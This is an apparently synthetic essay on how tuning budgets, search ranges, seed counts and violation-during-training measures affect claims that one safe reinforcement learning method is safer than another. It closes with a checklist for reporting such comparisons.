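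CRAX contains a real example in which the chance of finding a setting that meets the cost limit depends on the tuning budget. On Point Push, P3O met the limit of 25 at two of its 11 shared settings, counting one whose cost rounds to 25.0. A researcher who tried three of the 11 at random would have a 49% chance of trying at least one of those two, and a researcher who tried eight would have a 95% chance. If costs up to one unit over the limit were accepted, all 11 settings would pass, and the budget would affect only the reward.

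### When more tuning makes the choice worse

*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) proposed a protocol that separates the feedback used for tuning from the chosen policy's actual performance. The protocol is for offline learning, where many researchers still tune by testing policies in the environment, often without reporting how much testing they did. It defines a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each hyperparameter. The ranges must stay the same for every dataset, because changing them would in effect create a new method each time.

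Jackson and colleagues trained 20 policies per algorithm, at randomly drawn settings, and recorded each policy's scores over many episodes. They then simulated a tuner that tests eight of the policies one episode at a time, favouring those that have done well or that it has rarely tried. After every episode, they recorded the true average score of the policy that looked best. They averaged 500 simulations to get a curve of true performance against the number of test episodes.

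More testing sometimes led to a worse choice. On one task, some policies had mediocre average scores but higher best scores than the policies that did consistently well. Over the first few episodes, the tuner became more likely to encounter one of these lucky scores and pick the wrong policy, so the true score of its choice fell before recovering.

A similar effect could reduce safety, and it doesn't go away. In the earlier example, half the settings have a true cost of 23, and the other half have a true cost of 27 and earn more reward. With one trial and three seeds, 24% of the settings that pass are unsafe. With ten trials, the usual rule picks an unsafe setting about 73% of the time, and with 20 trials about 93%. The reported reward rises with the budget, while the measured cost of the chosen setting still looks acceptable. A performance-by-budget curve for a safe method should therefore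 show the cost of the chosen setting in new runs.

A curve can also show that a method needs little tuning. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied the protocol to its method, BGP, on one maze task. BGP's expected success rate was 65% after a single evaluation, 80% after 35 and 84% after 200. The best of the three baselines reached 53% after being tuned for that task. BGP's advantage on this task can't come from a larger search, although one task is weak evidence about others.

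### Do equal trials favour simple methods?

A fixed number of trials covers a small search space better than a large one. Suppose a third of each hyperparameter's range is good, and a combination works only if every value in it is good. A method with two hyperparameters, such as PPO-Lagrangian with its starting multiplier and step size, then has a 97% chance of finding a working combination in 30 random trials. A method with five, the number listed for FOCOPS, has a 12% chance and would need about 860 trials to reach 97%.

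The real disadvantage is probably much smaller. Omi and colleagues found that most of their algorithms were sensitive mainly to one to three hyperparameters, though these often differed between datasets. If only two of the five mattered, the second method would also have a 97% chance. Jackson and colleagues found that TD3-AWR beat one of the two algorithms it came from, even with few test episodes on some tasks, although its search covered a wider range.

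The disadvantage is also partly fair, because users have to tune the method too. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* gives its own method no extra trials for the two hyperparameters it adds. But researchers can avoid the disadvantage by fixing a new hyperparameter at a value they found during development. The declared search space then looks small because it leaves out that earlier search.

### Equal trials or equal computing time?

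Equal numbers of trials can require unequal resources. In the sentiment experiment, a logistic regression trial took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, while a neural network trial took 39 seconds on a graphics processor. In the time the network took to finish ten trials, logistic regression could have finished 250. Comparing the two by time instead of by number of trials would therefore delay the point at which the network outperforms logistic regression.

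Computing time isn't a neutral measure either, because it depends on the hardware and on how well the code is written. Jackson and colleagues rewrote a set of offline algorithms and cut training time by average factors of about 75 and 131 compared with two leading libraries. Such a rewrite would allow a method many more trials within a budget set in hours, without changing the algorithm. Counting simulated steps avoids this, but Bista notes that a method can need fewer steps and still take longer to train.

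The best unit for the tuning budget depends on what limits the method's users. In a simulator, that is usually computing time. On a real robot, it may be hours of operation or the number of violations during the search. The choice of unit could change the ranking, so a paper should report the other quantities as well.

Researchers also have to divide a tuning budget between settings and seeds. With 90 training runs, they could test 30 settings three times or nine settings ten times. Omi and colleagues found that scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. This favours testing more settings, but among the best quarter of settings the two sources of variation were about equal. For the constraint cost of a Lagrangian method, more seeds may be the better choice, since changing the settings in CRAX often moved the cost by less than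 one unit.

### Who draws the search range?

Two methods with equal tuning budgets can still be treated unequally if only one search range is centred on good values. This can happen unintentionally, since years of experience may have narrowed the sensible range for a popular baseline, while nobody knows the right range for a new method. Dodge and colleagues concede that there may be no simple way to make such a comparison fair.

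A published setting can also reflect a large tuning budget that the comparison doesn't count. Eimer and colleagues compared automatic searches with the hand-tuned setting of IDAAC, an algorithm for video games whose developers had used 810 runs to tune it. A new method given 30 trials would have had far less tuning than IDAAC at its published setting. The gap may matter less than it seems, because DEHB, one of the automatic searches, ranked slightly above the hand-tuned setting after only 16 runs.

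Shared settings can also favour one method. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* switches off reward normalisation, which continually rescales the reward, for its own method and every baseline. It does so because an earlier version of its method collapsed on one benchmark with normalisation on. Some baselines might have done better with normalisation.

Omi and colleagues offer a partial check on the ranges. For each algorithm, they measured the share of trials with at least one value within 5% of the edge of its range, both among the best 10% of trials and among all trials. A higher share among the best trials suggests that better values may lie outside the range. The median difference was only 0.1 percentage points, but it was 4.8 points for CQL. The check can detect a range that cuts off good values, but not one so wide that most of the trials are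 wasted.

Bista's standard is that every algorithm should get a comparable opportunity to perform well, which doesn't require identical settings. A researcher should state the search ranges, the number of trials, the selection measure and whether it included safety, whether all methods used the same tuning scenarios, and whether the final results reuse tuning runs. This standard fits the problem better than requiring equal counts of any kind, but it relies on researchers, who usually have a method to promote, to judge what is comparable.

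An unequal budget can settle some of these doubts if it favours the baseline. Bista calls a baseline strong if it has had at least as much care and computing power as the new method. By the reasoning of Dodge and colleagues, more trials won't overturn a method's win if it had the smaller budget, but a win with the larger budget may be due to the extra trials. For a safety claim, the most convincing result would be a new method that meets the limit on new seeds after a few tuning trials, while a baseline with many more trials and a sensible search range does not.

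### How many trials are enough, and who can afford them?

Omi and colleagues ran up to 200 trials for each algorithm on each dataset and checked how few trials would have led to the same conclusions. On tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot's joints, most of the improvement in score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. On Atari games, the ranking mostly settled within 10 to 25 trials, while scores kept rising. Omi and colleagues suggest 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. Nobody has established how many trials it takes to rank algorithms reliably by constraint satisfaction.

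Their study took nearly a million GPU hours, and very few groups could run one that large. Fast simulators make a smaller version realistic. If each method gets 25 trials with three seeds in each environment, followed by 30 new seeds for the chosen setting, then testing CRAX's seven safe methods in eight environments at one level of difficulty takes 5,880 runs. The main CRAX evaluation had 1,920 runs and took two weeks on one GPU, so this protocol would take about six weeks. On Safety-Gymnasium, it would take about three years by Tomilin and colleagues' estimate.

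Tomilin and colleagues present practical sweeps and extra seeds as a main benefit of CRAX, but they kept the untuned starting values in their main comparison. Its speed makes it harder to justify not tuning, though researchers can also use the time saved for longer training, more environments or harder tasks.

Stopping bad trials early is another way to save time. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* ends a trial if its score is below the median of earlier trials after 300,000 steps. This works for reward if good settings tend to do well from the start, as Eimer and colleagues observed. It is riskier for cost because Lagrangian methods often exceed the limit early in training. A search that stopped trials for high early cost could therefore discard settings that would have ended up safe.

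## What must a comparison show before one method can be called safer?

An equal budget helps to show which of two methods is safer after that much tuning. But "method A is safer than method B" can mean three different things, and the same results may support one of them and contradict another:

- **Existence claim:** there is some setting at which A beats B.
- **Tuned claim:** A beats B after a stated amount of tuning.
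- **Untuned claim:** A beats B in a new environment, at settings nobody adjusted for it.

### The evidence each claim needs

One setting with enough seeds can show that A is able to stay within the cost limit. Showing that B can't is much harder. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a learning rule that diverges with every seed when its momentum is 0.9. The rule might still converge at 0.1 or 0.99, so showing that it always fails requires testing a dense range of values. Similarly, a thousand runs of PPO-Lagrangian at one multiplier step size can't show that the method is unsafe at other step sizes. The guide therefore recommends putting more effort into the baseline than into the new method, or testing in an environment where the baseline's own developers got good results.

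Bista points out in a textbook that any safe method should have fewer violations than plain PPO, which ignores cost. A stronger comparison would include PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and a hand-written safety controller as baselines.

A claim about a tuned method needs a stated tuning budget and a final test on new seeds, for the reasons Eimer and colleagues gave. Even then, the confidence interval from the new seeds describes only the chosen setting, and a repeat of the search might choose a different one. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* suggests estimating this uncertainty by resampling. The researcher draws runs at random, with replacement, from those already collected for each setting, selects the best setting again, and repeats this many times. If the selected settings have very different costs, the result of tuning depends heavily on luck.

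To make a claim about performance without tuning, researchers have to fix the settings before they see the new environment. A method's average rank in other environments is a poor guide to how it will rank in a new one. Omi and colleagues checked how often the three algorithms with the best average scores in other families of environments included the best one for a new dataset. The top three included it for 47% of datasets, compared with the 30% expected from picking three of the ten algorithms at random. The check covered only reward.

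Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a test between the tuned and untuned cases, in which researchers tune on only the first k percent of an agent's lifetime and then keep the settings fixed. With k at 1, DQN's performance collapsed on two tasks soon after tuning ended. One reason may be that short trials favour fast learning. On one of the tasks, tuning on 1% of the lifetime selected a learning rate ten times higher than tuning on all of it. These tasks had no constraint costs, but a short trial could also give a misleading estimate of cost.

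Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing safety without task-specific tuning in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. They tuned CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and PID Lagrangian on intact simulated robots, then removed and restored the robots' legs during training. CPO had the lowest total cost on one robot and PID Lagrangian on the other, but the differences between CPO and PID Lagrangian were small compared with the noise.

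In a third benchmark, a robot arm had to do household tasks without tipping a mug. CPO's cost jumped when the task changed from closing a faucet to pushing a button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. PID Lagrangian had about a quarter of CPO's total cost, but it completed 1% of its tasks, while CPO completed 85%. Coursey and colleagues didn't retune the methods after each change, so we can't tell from the results whether unsuitable settings caused the failures.

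### One sweep, three answers

The CRAX sweep by Tomilin and colleagues shows how easily a reader can mistake a claim that a method meets the limit at some setting for a claim that it does so without tuning. These are the results for P3O and PPO-Lagrangian on Reacher Reach, where the limit is 25 and each method had 11 settings.

| | P3O | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost at any setting | 22.1 | 22.8 |
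| Highest reward within the limit (cost) | 116.4 (22.1) | 117.3 (24.3) |
| Settings within the limit | 5 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Reward at the starting setting (cost) | 28.9 (32.2) | 38.0 (25.6) |

At the starting setting, which came from tasks with no cost limit, P3O exceeded the limit by 7.2 and PPO-Lagrangian by only 0.6. After tuning over all 11 settings, the two methods were almost equal. A paper could truthfully report only that P3O's lowest cost in the sweep was below PPO-Lagrangian's, which might mislead someone choosing a method for a new robot arm into thinking P3O is the safer one to start with.

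The sweep used only three seeds per setting, so it illustrates the misreading but doesn't establish which method is safer. Both methods met the limit at the starting setting in the main comparison.

### When tuned performance is the right measure

Engineers usually tune a controller for the machine it will run on. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) calls accurate tuning essential in control and robotics. It reviews 110 papers in which researchers tuned controllers on real hardware with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to choose the next one.

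For engineers who can tune a method on each machine, the relevant claim is about its safety after tuning. If the method needs a different multiplier step size on each machine, they can find one, and a rule against such tuning would exclude methods that work well in practice.

On real equipment, however, a method that is very safe after 50 tuning trials may have broken the robot on the fifth. A comparison should therefore count violations during tuning, because leaving them out favours methods that need a lot of it.

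### Counting violations before the final policy

Tomilin and colleagues measure how far a method exceeds the limit during training. In words, their formula is:

cumulative violation = (average over training of max(C(t) − d, 0)) / d,

where C(t) is the cost per episode after t steps and d is the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and a method has a cost of 75 for the first half of training and 25 for the second. Its excess is 50 for half the time, or 25 on average, so its cumulative violation is 1. A method that stays at 25 throughout scores 0, although the final costs are identical.

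They applied the measure to PPO-Lagrangian, PID Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS at the easiest level of CRAX. P3O had the highest violation on every task where any method exceeded the limit, except Point Circle. On Humanoid Velocity, where a simulated human body runs under a speed limit, P3O's average excess was larger than the cost limit itself, yet it finished with a safe cost of 19.3. P3O also learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, so a researcher who looked only at reward and final cost would miss the violations that came with that speed.

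The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. On Humanoid Velocity, PPO-Lagrangian ended with a slightly lower cost than PID Lagrangian (12.0 versus 14.3) but had more violations during training. PID Lagrangian, which adds terms to damp swings in cost, had fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the limit, as its designers intended. FOCOPS never exceeded the limit on Humanoid Velocity, but it barely learned to run.

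Researchers should calculate how far each run exceeds the cost limit before averaging. If the limit is 25 and two runs have costs of 35 and 15, their average cost is 25, which hides the first run's excess of 10.

The same measure can include tuning. Suppose a training run lasts 1,000 episodes. Method A has a cumulative violation of 0.5 but needs ten trials to find a good setting, while method B has a violation of 1 but works at its default. A's search produces 0.5 × 25 × 1,000 × 10 = 125,000 units of excess cost, and B's single run produces 25,000. A looks safer in any one run, but getting it to work produces five times as much excess cost. The CRAX sweeps give only final rewards and costs, so they can't be used to measure this effect for real methods.

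### Tuning without unsafe trials

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) distinguishes searches that try to avoid every unsafe trial, those that allow a fixed number of violations, and those that require only the final result to be safe. Nearly all tuning in safe reinforcement learning comparisons is of the last kind, because it happens in simulators.

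SafeOpt, a well-known method for avoiding unsafe trials, starts from a setting known to be safe and tries only settings that its model predicts, with high confidence, will also be safe. This caution makes it slow. *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC* (2025), which proposes a faster alternative, notes that SafeOpt tends to explore the whole safe region, including parts that can't contain the best setting. With more than about ten parameters, methods like SafeOpt may struggle to expand the safe region at all.

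The tuner also has its own settings. Stenger and colleagues report that in most practical applications, users set the width of the safety margin by rule of thumb, often at two or three standard deviations, because the theoretically justified values tend to be too conservative. Setting the width this way often invalidates the formal guarantee, though the search may still be usefully cautious. In one study they cite, poor settings for the statistical model led to real violations.

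Tools for tuning controllers safely don't transfer easily to reinforcement learning. In controller tuning, a trial can be a short experiment with a fixed controller, such as 30 seconds of balancing a pole on a cart. In reinforcement learning, each trial is a whole training run, and the agent may break the constraint many times before it learns a safe policy. A safe tuner would therefore have to predict the violations during training as well as the final cost.

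### Meta SAC-Lag

Another approach is to adjust the hyperparameters during a single training run, which reduces the need for separate trials. *Meta SAC-Lag* (Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues, 2024) does this with a Lagrangian version of SAC. After each ordinary update, the algorithm calculates how a small change in a hyperparameter would affect the updated policy's performance on a second objective, and adjusts the hyperparameter accordingly. It does this for the entropy temperature, which controls exploration, and for the safety threshold, which limits the predicted chance of a violation.

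Meta SAC-Lag had a lower violation rate than an ordinary SAC-Lagrangian on three of five simulated tasks and a higher one on the other two. The ordinary SAC-Lagrangian's threshold and starting multiplier had been tuned for each task.

| Task | Tuned SAC-Lagrangian: violation rate | Meta SAC-Lag: violation rate | Starting multiplier (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid running | 0.42 | 0.49 | 10 |
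| Closing a drawer | 0.69 | 0.20 | 10 |
| Car circling between walls | 0.10 | 0.31 | 100 |
| Pushing a box upright | 0.66 | 0.004 | 1,000 |
| Turning an egg by hand | 0.21 | 0.11 | 100 |

Meta SAC-Lag took its starting multiplier from the tuned baseline (last column), and the values differ by a factor of 100 between tasks. The method therefore removed only some of the tuning, so these results support a claim about performance with less tuning, but not about performance without tuning.

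Honari and colleagues also trained the method on a real Kinova robot arm, which had to carry a mug of coffee and pour it into a cup without spilling or colliding with anything. It did about as well as versions trained in simulation. This was an unusual and useful test, but they report only the arm's success rate, acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). They don't report the number of spills and collisions during training, which would have shown how safe it was to learn the task on real equipment.

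### How many seeds are enough?

The number of seeds needed to support a safety claim depends on how close the measured cost is to the limit. Tomilin and colleagues' seed study gives a rough guide to how many are needed.

The next table applies its 95% confidence intervals to a limit of 25. The half-width is how far an interval extends on either side of the mean, as a percentage of the mean. The last column gives the highest measured cost at which the whole interval would be within the limit.

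| Seeds | Half-width | Highest measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 13.2 |
| 3 | 40% | 17.9 |
| 5 | 22% | 20.5 |
| 10, steadiest tasks | 5% | 23.8 |
| 10, most erratic tasks | 30% | 19.2 |

The conversion is rough, but it shows that a measured cost of 24 from three or five seeds is weak evidence of safety. A Lagrangian method that brings its cost to exactly 25 would almost never pass this test, no matter how many seeds were run.

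Showing that one method is safer than another takes even more data, because both costs are uncertain. Suppose two methods, each run with five seeds, have measured costs of 18 and 23. If the interval around each cost has a half-width of 22%, the difference of 5 has an interval of about ±6.4, so it could be due to chance. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* notes that pairing runs with the same seed can make such a comparison more sensitive, because both methods then face the same conditions.

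The guide also warns that a confidence interval describes the average over many trained agents, while a user may deploy only one. It recommends adding a tolerance interval, a range that should contain a given share of individual agents. For a safety claim, the interval could show that one agent in ten has a cost of 60 even though the average is clearly below 25.

### What a report should contain

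Two papers show that researchers can publish most of the necessary information in an appendix. Günster and colleagues list every configuration they tried for each baseline, including learning rates and cost budgets, and mark the one they used. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) also reports the Lagrangian baseline's reward and total number of violations during training for every combination of cost limit and multiplier step size. Readers can therefore add up the violations over the whole search and see how sensitive the baseline was to the step size. At one cost limit, its reward fell from 0.607 to zero as the step size rose from 0.01 to 0.15.

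The shielding paper also reports how each baseline's setting was chosen. The Lagrangian method used the setting with the fewest violations among those that solved the task. A baseline with a fixed penalty used the penalty with the fewest violations, whether or not the agent solved the task. That second rule could select an agent that stays safe by doing nothing, and readers can check for this only because the paper states the rule.

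A report that calls one method safer should say which of the three claims it is making, and give the following for every method:

1. **Settings tried:** all values and ranges, including penalty weights and training limits, and how many trials each method had in each environment.
2. **Selection rule:** how reward and cost determined the choice, and what happened if no setting met the limit.
3. **Seeds:** how many the researchers used for tuning and for the final test, and whether the two sets were separate.
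4. **Cost:** the average and its confidence interval in each environment, instead of only a "safe" label, with the reward beside it.
5. **Violations before the final policy:** the excess cost during the final training runs, and the total over all tuning runs, including those for rejected settings.

For one method in one environment, the entry might read: "Over 20 new seeds, reward was 31.2 and cost was 21.4 (95% interval 19.8 to 23.0). We tried 30 settings on three seeds each and chose the one with the highest reward among those with a measured cost below 25. Cumulative violation was 0.4 in the final runs and averaged 0.9 over the 90 tuning runs."
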